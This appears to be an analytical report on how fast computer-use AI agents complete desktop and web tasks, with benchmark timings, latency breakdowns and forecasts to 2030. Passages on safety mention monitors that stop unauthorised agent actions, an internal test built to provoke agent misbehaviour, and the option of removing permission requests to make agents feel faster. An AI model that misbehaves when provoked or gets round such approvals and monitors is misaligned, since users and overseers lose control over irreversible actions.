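Aggarwal and colleagues blame training, because the models haven't practised on desktops that respond at different speeds. Agents already have the controls they need. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), for example, lists one action that waits for the screen to update and another that requests a new screenshot. An agent could open Save As, pause for a tenth of a second and take the screenshot in one batch, without another model call. It would only have to learn how long each kind of program takes to respond.

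Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes the opposite problem. The company trained its model, FDM-1, on screen recordings, which have no lag between seeing and acting, so its engineers worked to remove lag from the test machines to match. Both cases suggest that a model's timing depends on the timing in its training. A direct test would be to train one model at several speeds and repeat the FastCUA experiment.

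Even a well-trained agent can't predict exactly how long a web page will take to load each time. Su and colleagues use a second, much smaller model, NightWatch, to monitor the screen and end the agent's wait once the screen has settled. NightWatch has 0.8 billion weights and checks ten frames a second. The team trained it on recordings of agents at work, and labelled a screen as settled only if nothing changed in the moments that followed.

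On 100 OSWorld tasks, with an agent running on the large model MiMo-V2.6-Flash, NightWatch cut the time spent outside model calls by a third, from 197 seconds to 133. The success rate stayed about the same. Total task time fell by only 8 per cent, from 666 seconds to 615, because model calls took up most of it. With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, total task time fell by 11 per cent.

A simpler rule is to wait until the pixels stop changing, but they can stop before the page has finished loading. In a separate comparison, an agent using that rule took 771 seconds per task, versus 612 with NightWatch.

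Watching the screen also adds a delay of about 0.3 seconds, the time NightWatch needs to judge whether the screen has settled. *WaitLens* (2026), which applies a similar idea to software testing, warns that the gain may be small where the fixed waits are already short.

### Slow websites and distant machines

Aggarwal and colleagues left out tasks that depend on live websites, which can be slow, so their timings probably understate the delays of ordinary browsing.

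Browser Use's web-agent software lets developers cut its minimum wait for a page, for example to 0.1 seconds, but this doesn't make the website send the page any sooner.

A rate limit, which caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, sets a minimum time for a task. If a site allows 10 page requests a minute and a task needs 30, the task takes about three minutes however fast the model is. Faster agents will run into such limits more often.

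Many agents also use a browser that runs in a data centre and takes time to start. Steel's *Remote Browser Benchmark* measured complete sessions on five such services, and the averages ranged from 0.9 seconds on Steel's own service to 8.0 seconds on the slowest. On the slowest service, one session in a hundred took about 14 seconds or more. This delay usually occurs once per task, so it matters for a 15-second task but hardly affects a 15-minute one.

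The distance between the agent and the desktop matters less. FastCUA keeps both in the same region, where communication adds about 5 milliseconds per action. A network round trip between New York and London takes roughly 70 milliseconds. That is negligible beside a two-second wait, but it would use up most of the 100 milliseconds within which a response feels immediate.

### Delays kept on purpose

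Some delays exist to stop an agent from doing something its user would regret. When Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac in November 2026, it let users approve key actions before Gemini carries them out, according to Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*. Appleosophy, citing Bloomberg, reports that Gemini pauses for logins, payments and other sensitive actions. macOS 27.3 also makes users confirm more permissions for apps that control other apps, according to ifun.de's *Google Gemini*.

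How long an approval takes depends on the person. If a task takes an agent 90 seconds of work and the user takes five seconds to approve a step, the task takes about 6 per cent longer. If the user takes half an hour, the task takes 21 times as long.

Agents can avoid some of this waiting by asking questions early and continuing to work. OpenAI says that in Codex, Astra can ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes a sensible assumption where appropriate, but it still waits for the user's answer on decisions with serious consequences.

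Automatic safety checks can also interrupt a task. OpenAI runs separate programs that examine Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. The company acknowledges that these checks sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action. For developers using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens, so the average delay is unknown.

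OpenAI's internal test of computer-use safety uses tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. On this test, an automatic review of actions cut the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0 to 4.3 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent for Astra. A more trustworthy model might therefore need fewer interruptions. But OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards for Astra because the model is so capable at cybersecurity, so a better model can bring more checks.

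### Working without the screen

An agent that uses commands instead of clicks avoids much of the waiting problem, because a command normally returns a result when it finishes and the agent doesn't have to guess when to look. One command can also replace many clicks, as Astra's spreadsheet formula did. Google is adding direct connections for this purpose, and Appleosophy lists the design programs Blender and Autodesk Fusion among them.

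Most of the evidence on how much time this saves comes from companies that sell the tools. Tabbit's *The fastest, leanest browser for AI agents* compares three ways of controlling a browser, using the same model and machine and 75 runs each. Tabbit's command-line tool took a median of 121 seconds, against 141 for Codex working through Chrome, with almost the same number of correct answers (48 and 47). Agent Browser, which also takes typed commands, took 210 seconds, so typed commands alone don't guarantee speed.

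Browser Use's agents read a web page's underlying structure, which lists its links, buttons and text, rather than relying on screenshots. In a comparison on Online-Mind2Web, a set of everyday web tasks, Browser Use reported that its first model averaged 68 seconds per task, while four rivals averaged 225 to 330. But the company's co-founder, Zunic, explains in *The Fastest Web Agent in the World* that these figures count only the model's time. If page loading and other delays added a minute to every task, Browser Use's speed advantage would shrink from 3.3–4.9 times to 2.2–3.0 times.

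General models caught up quickly in later tests, also by Browser Use. The January and October tests used different tasks, so results are comparable only within each test.

| Browser Use's test | Model | Score | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | BU 2.0 (specialised) | 83.3% | 62 s |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 104 s |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 196 s |
| October 2026 | BU fast (specialised) | 72.9 | 9.2 min |
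| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 77.9 | 8.7 min |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra (high) | 79.0 | 8.8 min |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (high) | 81.3 | 14.3 min |

In January, Browser Use had a model that matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 40 per cent less time. By October, according to Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), the general model Astra was slightly faster than the company's own fast model and scored five points higher. Browser Use's model was still cheaper, at 11 cents per task against $10.77 for Astra. The general models ran in a different harness, which may account for some of the difference in time.

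Wizwand's *Web Agent Automation on Gitlab (End-to-end latency)* shows a much larger gain. It lists 9.9 seconds for a system called JIT-Planner, compared with 133 for OpenAI's computer-use agent and 166 for Anthropic's. It doesn't give success rates or describe the method, so JIT-Planner may have done an easier version of the job or often gotten it wrong.

### Working in the background and in parallel

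Gemini works in a separate window on the Mac and shows a live preview, so the user can keep using the mouse and keyboard. This makes the wait less annoying but no shorter. It also slows approvals, since someone writing a report in another window may not notice that Gemini is waiting for them to approve a payment.

Running several agents at once shortens a job if its parts don't depend on each other. If collecting prices from one supplier's website takes 90 seconds, one agent needs 15 minutes to cover ten suppliers. Ten agents, each with its own desktop, need 90 seconds, plus perhaps half a minute to combine the results. In practice, the collection takes as long as the slowest agent. If all the prices are on one site, ten agents also reach its rate limit ten times sooner. An expense claim would gain less, because the agent can't fill in the form until it has found the purchases.

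Programming projects can use far more agents. Willison reports that about 2,000 ran at once on FastRender, a project to build a web browser, with about 300 on each large machine. The supply of agents is therefore unlikely to limit an ordinary office job. How far the work can be divided is a bigger constraint.

### Models that act many times a second

Parallel agents don't help in a video game or the last seconds of an auction, where one agent has to keep up with a changing screen. Some companies have built models specifically for speed.

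FDM-1 is the fastest of them. It takes in video at 30 frames per second and produces key presses and small mouse movements, with no written reasoning in between. Standard Intelligence measured 11 milliseconds from screen capture to action, well within the 33 milliseconds each frame lasts. To train FDM-1, the company first built a model that infers key presses and mouse movements from a recording. That model then labelled videos from an 11-million-hour collection, and FDM-1 learned to predict the next action. OpenAI had earlier used the same approach on 70,000 hours of video to train a model that played Minecraft at 20 actions a second.

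So far the evidence for FDM-1 is mainly demonstrations. The model shaped a gear in Blender, found a fault in a mock banking app, and steered a real car with the arrow keys after training on less than an hour of driving data. Standard Intelligence also charts the model's progress on internal tests of skills such as typing and hitting targets with the mouse. The company gives no success rate for complete office tasks, such as filing an expense claim, so outsiders can't tell whether FDM-1 could do them.

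*NitroGen* (2026) does report success rates, but for games. Its model succeeded up to 52 per cent more often on unfamiliar games than models trained from scratch. A rise from 20 to 30 per cent, for example, would be a relative gain of about that size.

Independent tests show that a quick reply isn't enough. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks in which the screen kept changing, such as winning a live auction or steering a snake towards apples. Jev 1.13, a model that picks from set answers instead of writing text, replied in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8 per cent of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra at high effort was slower but managed 36 per cent.

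Slowness still caused many failures. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the researchers froze the screen while the model was thinking, but only 14 and 24 per cent, respectively, in real time. In a board game with a ten-second limit, Gemini kept rechecking its first move and answered after 12.5 seconds. The fast models rarely failed in that way. They more often misjudged whether to act or wait.

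Tang and colleagues also tested 27 people. They completed 72 per cent of the games, compared with 32 per cent for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds per action. On the web tasks, Astra completed 52 per cent and the people completed 7 per cent. The researchers suggest that people needed time to understand unfamiliar rules, so the web result is a poor guide to how Astra compares with someone who knows the site.

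A large model can also work with a fast helper, which may not require the model to think faster. In a test by Chen and Wang, an agent had to click a moving balloon. It chose the right spot in its screenshot, but the balloon moved before the click arrived. In one example, the click missed by 84 pixels. When the helper, a controller, updated the click to the balloon's latest position, success at the higher speeds rose from 0 to 100 per cent, although the model call took just as long. The method works because clicking the balloon is still the right action after it moves. If the right action changes, the model has to decide again.

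NightWatch can make an agent start again in such cases. In a colour-matching game, the agent took 5.8 seconds to order a click on a cyan square, and by then the squares had rotated. NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent's next attempt succeeded. Over 49 tasks on changing web pages, the success rate with MiMo rose from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent, but results varied by four or five points between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. With Qwen, the success rate stayed at 34.7 per cent.

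The helper has to be fast itself. When Su and colleagues replaced NightWatch with a decision model more than 30 times its size, each check took 7.6 seconds and the success rate with MiMo was only 32.7 per cent. Cancelling a click also doesn't speed up the next decision, so on screens that change faster than the large model can reply, such as the quickest games in the test, every new action is out of date before it arrives.

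## How soon could multi-step computer use become near-real-time?

Agents will probably match a practised person's time on short routine tasks around the end of 2027, though customers may have to pay extra for the speed. Agents are already faster than people on jobs of an hour or more, so the date for those depends on when agents can finish most of them properly. Agents probably won't be able to work alongside someone click by click, or keep up with a changing screen, until about 2029. These dates are rough because few people have published forecasts of agents' speed and the best timings cover only a few months of progress.

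### Forecasts and their record

Most AI forecasts are about what systems will be able to do. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) cites questions from the forecasting site Metaculus on when AI would reach certain scores in programming and mathematics. Answers to these questions don't establish when computer use will become near-real-time, because an agent could earn those scores while working slowly. Most forecasts that mention agents' speed come from laboratories and contain no numbers.

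Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024. In *Developing a computer use model*, the company called it "slow and often error-prone" but expected it to "rapidly improve to become faster, more reliable, and more useful". In the product announcement, it expected rapid improvement "in the coming months".

Reliability improved within months. Anthropic's new model completed 14.9 per cent of OSWorld tasks, or 22.0 per cent when allowed more steps, and OpenAI's Operator scored well above both figures the following January. Speed took longer to improve. Anthropic published no task times for comparison, but the agents that Abhyankar and colleagues timed in 2025 still needed 20 to 30 seconds per step and often many minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra now averages about 90 seconds per task.

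Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) predicted that agents would eventually skip the human interface and work "code-to-code". That has partly happened, since GPT-5.5 worked mostly through methods other than clicking on OSWorld 2.0.

Google made a similar promise in December 2024, when Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that the browser agent Project Mariner was "slow to complete tasks today, which will improve rapidly over time". Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* reported that Mariner took close to 12 minutes to find contact details for four companies in a demonstration. Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner*, so nobody can repeat the demonstration on a newer version. Google's later models are fast on OSWorld, but its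 tasks are different from the one in the demonstration.

By September 2026, OpenAI was saying that Astra could take on many time-consuming life tasks "faster than you can". That is true of many long tasks, and of short ones if the person is new to the software, but Astra isn't yet faster than a practised person at short tasks.

Three other forecasts give numbers for how fast a model thinks or writes, but not for how long it takes to finish a task. Steinhardt predicted that models in 2030 would generate words at 5 times the speed of human thought, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated speeds for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026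 or take much longer.

Steinhardt puts human thought at 380 words per minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second, which allows a rough comparison.

| Forecast | For when | Times human speed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, median | 2030 | 5 | 42 |
| Steinhardt, range | 2030 | 0.5–20 | 4–170 |
| Dean | First quarter of 2027 | – | 230 |
| Dean | Last quarter of 2027 | – | 430 |
| Amodei | 2026 at the earliest | 10–100 | 84–840 |

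Steinhardt's median looks too low. Astra already writes about 50 tokens per second at the standard price, more than three years before the forecast's date, and the fast tiers are well above the top of the forecast's range. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt settled on 5 times human speed because further gains would bring diminishing practical benefits. That was reasonable for a chatbot, but an agent that writes hundreds of tokens before each click benefits from much higher speeds.

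Dean's predicted dates are all still in the future, but the peak speeds of OpenAI's Ultrafast tiers, 300 tokens per second for Astra and 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol, are already in or above the predicted range. However, Dean's figures are averages for all the agents a leading company would run on its own research, which are much harder to reach than the peak speed of an expensive tier. They also assume that the best models shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Dean's summary gives an even higher figure of 500 words per second by the end of 2027, which is about 670 tokens per second rather than 430.

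AI agents seem much further from Amodei's speed range when taking actions than when producing text. A practised person takes about 2.5 seconds to think, point and click, so ten times human speed would be one action every quarter of a second. Astra at low effort averages 4.7 seconds per action. Amodei added that software response times might limit the AI's speed, and repeated this in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

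### An estimate from Astra's 90 seconds

The forecasts are inconclusive, so the best starting point is measured speed. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Astra at low effort took 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task, writing 1,579 tokens in 5.9 action batches.

The researchers didn't record how fast the model was writing, but 50 tokens per second fits most readings by Artificial Analysis. At that speed, writing took 31.6 seconds. Environment time and pauses took 13.8, which leaves 44.1 for starting replies and for the harness. If writing became eight times faster and nothing else changed, the task would take

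89.5 − 31.6 + 31.6 ÷ 8 = 61.9 seconds

| Assumed writing speed | Writing | Starting replies and harness | Environment and pauses | Task time if writing is 8 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens per second | 52.6 s | 23.1 s | 13.8 s | 43 s |
| 50 tokens per second | 31.6 s | 44.1 s | 13.8 s | 62 s |
| 100 tokens per second | 15.8 s | 59.9 s | 13.8 s | 76 s |

The slower Astra was writing during the test, the more a faster tier would help. But its speed can't have been much below 30 tokens per second, because it would have averaged 21 even if it had spent all 75.7 seconds of its agent time writing. Even at 21, the task would still take 23 seconds after an eightfold gain, so faster writing alone wouldn't bring it down to ten seconds, whatever Astra's speed was during the test.

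At the most likely speed, other delays make up the largest part of the task time, at 44 seconds or about 7.5 seconds per batch. Some of this is the wait for the first token, which Epoch AI measured at 2.5 seconds for Astra with an uncached input of 50,000 tokens. The Codex harness may also need more than one model call per batch, because Astra has to request its own screenshots. With two calls per batch, waiting for first tokens would account for about 29 of the 44 seconds.

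A leaner harness would probably help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which apparently ran without Codex, took 100 seconds per task at low effort. If Sol wrote 54 tokens per second and the desktop took as long per batch as it did for Astra, about 4 seconds per model call remain unexplained, roughly half of Astra's delay per batch.

Aggarwal and colleagues also calculated how long each agent would take if every model wrote 100 tokens per second and the only other delay were environment time. Astra's task would then take about 30 seconds instead of 90. Doubling the writing speed would save 16 seconds, and removing the delays around each reply would save 44.

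### What a ten-second task would require

Ten seconds is Nielsen's limit for keeping someone's attention. To reach it, Astra would have to cut every part of the task by a factor of at least five. One possible combination is:

| Part of the task | Now | Ten-second task | How it could get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 31.6 s | 2.7 s | 800 tokens at 300 per second |
| Starting replies and harness | 44.1 s | 4.5 s | 3 batches with 1.5 s each |
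| Environment and pauses | 13.8 s | 2.7 s | 3 batches with 0.9 s each |
| Total | 89.5 s | 9.9 s | |

Some parts of near-real-time computer use already exist. Astra Ultrafast peaks at 300 tokens per second, and Epoch AI measured first-token delays of about a second for Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The Save As window that Astra missed in the FastCUA test took only about a tenth of a second to appear.

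Cutting the number of batches is harder. Astra once finished the film-titles spreadsheet in two batches, but that run still took 40 seconds, or about 20 seconds per batch. Bigger batches take longer to plan, so an agent that halves the number of batches won't necessarily halve the tokens.

### Three scenarios for short and long tasks

A practised person taking the shortest route would need about 15 seconds for an average OSWorld browser task and 33 seconds for a spreadsheet task, plus time for typing and loading. These times are the task-level standard for short jobs, and they are easier to meet than a ten-second limit.

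The slow scenario assumes that the standard writing speed grows by 15 per cent a year and that laboratories use any other gains to let models think more. The middle scenario combines improvements that already exist separately. It assumes 1,230 tokens, based on the 22 per cent reduction OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on professional projects, a 4-second delay per batch, which is close to Sol's, and half the current environment time. The fast scenario is the ten-second task.

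| | Now | Slow (end of 2030) | Middle (end of 2027) | Fast (end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 50 | 87 | 150 | 300 |
| Tokens per short task | 1,579 | 1,579 | 1,230 | 800 |
| Action batches | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reply and harness delay per batch | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 4 s | 1.5 s |
| Environment time per batch | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| Short task | 90 s | 76 s | 34 s | 10 s |
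| Long task (OSWorld 2.0) | 15 min | 13 min | 6 min | under 2 min |

The last row starts from Astra's 914 seconds at high effort. It assumes that the desktop takes as long per batch as it does on short tasks, and that each part of the time shrinks in the same proportion. This is optimistic in the fast scenario, because an agent can't plan as far ahead when a new email can change the task halfway through.

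In the middle scenario, agents are as fast as a practised person on spreadsheets by the end of 2027 but still take about twice as long in a browser. In the slow scenario, they are still slower than a practised person at both in 2030.

Many everyday jobs take the agent longer than the short tasks in the table, but well under 15 minutes. On MyPCBench, a test of personalised computer tasks, Astra at low effort scored 89.9 per cent and took an average of 514 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes. That is much too long to sit and watch, but too short to get much other work done. If these tasks sped up as much as the short ones do in the middle scenario, they would take a little over three minutes.

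Agents are already fast enough to meet the task-level standard for hour-long jobs. They fall short mainly because they don't fully complete enough of them. On the regular OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the best full-completion rate rose from about a fifth at the June launch to just under a third by autumn. It would reach half by the end of 2027 even if progress became much slower, so that date is a cautious middle estimate. Reaching 90 per cent would be far harder, because an agent would have to pass 99.6 per cent of checkpoints, assuming 27 per task and independent errors.

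Faster agents can retry failed tasks more often, but retrying does little to make them reliable. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra five times on the 50 short tasks, it completed 42 tasks every time and failed 6 every time. Taking the best of five attempts raised the completion rate only from 87.2 to 88.0 per cent. If long tasks behave the same way, an agent that fails one will usually fail it again, however quickly it can retry.

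### Working alongside a person, or with a live screen

To meet the action-level standard, the agent has to respond within about a second of each action. In *Ultra Instinct*, Jang (2025) described chat models as "1-2hz intelligence" because they took about half a second to begin a reply. After that delay, writing 150 tokens at 300 tokens per second would take the other half-second, leaving no time for the click. At 750 tokens per second, writing them would take 0.2 seconds, leaving 0.3 seconds for the software.

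Astra is well short of this. Artificial Analysis found that, at low effort, Astra took about 3 seconds to begin its answer, including any reasoning. Batching actions won't solve the problem. In the fast scenario, the agent averages about half a second per action, but the actions come in bursts of six or so, with a wait of about three seconds between bursts. Someone correcting each move would have to interrupt a burst that had already begun.

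Routine clicks don't need a frontier model's full reasoning, so a smaller model could handle them while the large one plans. This is the most likely way to reach the action level. In the fast scenario, it works by the end of 2027. In the middle scenario, it takes until 2029, because even small models needed 200 to 400 milliseconds to begin a reply in Jang's figures, and quick models still make poor choices. The length of the job matters less here, as long as caching keeps the model from rereading its history.

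An agent working on a live screen has to be both fast and accurate. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the fastest agent took about three times as long per action as people did, a gap that could close in two or three years. But the study's quickest model, which replied in under a second, still failed most of the tasks, so the middle estimate is 2029 rather than 2027.

Long live tasks, such as running an hour-long video call, are harder because one missed deadline can spoil the result. If a task has 100 deadlines and the agent meets each with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance of meeting them all is

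0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent

The dates below are for the best agents on sale, including expensive tiers. They are judgements based on the assumptions above, not the results of a fitted model.

| Standard | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action level, routine clicks in short or long jobs | After 2030 | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Task level, short routine tasks | After 2030 | End of 2027 | Mid-2027 |
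| Task level, hour-long jobs (at least half completed) | 2029 | End of 2027 | Early 2027 |
| Live screen, brief events | After 2030 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Live screen, hour-long jobs | After 2030 | After 2030 | 2029 |

### Why a trend line gives almost any date

A trend would not be a reliable substitute for these judgements, because the data can support almost any answer. OpenAI's models provide the closest comparison between two generations on the same tasks. At medium effort, the average time fell from 121 seconds with Sol to 90 with Astra. At low effort, it fell from 100 to 90, and at xhigh it rose from 108 to 127. The two models also seem to have used different harnesses.

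If each new generation cuts the time by 26 per cent, as at medium effort, getting from 90 seconds to ten would take about seven and a half generations. With the 47 per cent cut that OpenAI estimates for OSWorld 2.0, it would take three and a half. Astra came out less than two months after Sol, but future gaps of six months are just as plausible. Ten-second tasks would arrive in spring 2027 with the larger cut and the shorter gap, or in spring 2030 with the smaller cut and the longer gap. If the xhigh trend continued, they would never arrive.

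Trends in standard writing speed are no more reliable. According to Steinhardt, GPT-4 wrote about 12 tokens per second in June 2023, so the rise to Astra's 50 is roughly 50 per cent a year. But a reader commenting on *What will GPT-2030 look like?* noted that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 50 tokens per second shortly after its release in late 2023, and only about 20 later. Measured from GPT-4 Turbo's launch, speeds haven't risen in three years. Even at 50 per cent a year, the standard service wouldn't reach 300 tokens per second until 2031. The middle and fast scenarios therefore depend on fast tiers becoming cheaper.

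The tests are also changing, so results from different versions don't form a single trend. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that providers can change a model's speed after the test, and that as agents become more capable, researchers may need to check again whether the chosen tasks still represent the full benchmark.

Suppliers' exaggerations make little difference to the estimated task time. Harris gives Astra Ultrafast's gain as "up to" eightfold, so the typical gain is presumably lower. But if it were only fivefold, the estimate would rise from 62 seconds to 64, because writing is by then such a small part of the task.

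The biggest uncertainty is whether laboratories will use extra speed to shorten waits or to let models think longer. In Artificial Analysis's November measurements, Astra took 3 seconds to begin its answer at low effort, 6 at medium, 37 at high, 97 at xhigh and 200 at maximum. If it became eight times faster, it would still take 25 seconds to begin at maximum effort, about eight times as long as it now takes at low effort. Laboratories can also change how much a model thinks at a given setting. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the OSWorld time fell from 207 to 127 seconds at low effort but rose from 254 to 348 at high. Users who want quick results therefore depend on the lowest setting staying both fast and good.

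### Why it could happen sooner

AI models now help make themselves faster. Harris reports that Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's head of computing technology, told NVIDIA that OpenAI had used internal models to optimise the software behind Astra Ultrafast. Neither company says how much of the gain came from the models. Still, most of Astra's delay comes from ordinary software, such as harnesses, fixed waits and screenshot tools, rather than from text generation. Coding agents are good at improving this kind of software, and FastCUA has shown that a click and screenshot need only 39 milliseconds.

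Running a model of a given quality also gets cheaper quickly. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone make running such a model 3 to 10 times more efficient each year. They compared open models, whose prices should stay close to running costs, and used current prices so that better hardware wouldn't distort the trend. If a company used a threefold gain entirely for speed, 50 tokens per second could become 150 within a year, the speed in the middle scenario.

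The researchers were less certain that the trend would continue, and they measured prices rather than delays. They found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Cheaper input would help agents because they reread long histories, but it would not make them write faster.

New chips should help with writing. In Dean's list, NVIDIA's main chip for 2025–26 fetches 8 terabytes per second from memory, and a chip expected in 2027 fetches 19.2. That makes the maximum writing speed 2.4 times as high for a model of the same size, not counting delays in communication between chips. In *LLMs can be faster*, the essayist Gwern argues that human thought isn't a natural speed limit for AI, and compares future models with virtual-reality headsets that draw a new scene every 10 milliseconds. This is a good reason not to rule out the fast scenario, though Gwern doesn't say when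 it might happen.

### Why it could take longer

A company that offers faster output can serve fewer customers with the same chips. Dean gives an example with a projected 2027 chip and a model of 10 trillion parameters. One chip could serve 440 users at 45 tokens per second each, while ten chips working together could serve ten users at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each user would get text 30 times faster, but each chip would serve only one user instead of 440. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that capacity is likely to be scarcest for long agent sessions, so ordinary computer use may be the last to get such speeds.

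Better models can also cost more. Astra's token prices are 2.5 times Sol's launch prices, according to Artificial Analysis. Astra generates fewer tokens, so the average cost of an OSWorld task at medium effort rose only from $0.54 to $0.60 in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests. But once it becomes difficult to reduce token use further, higher token prices will raise the cost of a task almost proportionally, and fewer people will want to pay a fast-tier surcharge on top.

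Safety checks will take up a growing share of task time as agents get faster. An approval that takes the user five seconds adds about 6 per cent to a 90-second task but 50 per cent to a ten-second one. TestingCatalog's *Google expands Project Mariner access to more Ultra subscribers* reported in June 2025 that frequent permission requests contributed to complaints that Mariner felt slow, even for a simple Google search. A developer could make the agent feel much faster by removing many of these requests, without improving the model. But most users will probably still want to approve payments and messages that can't be undone.
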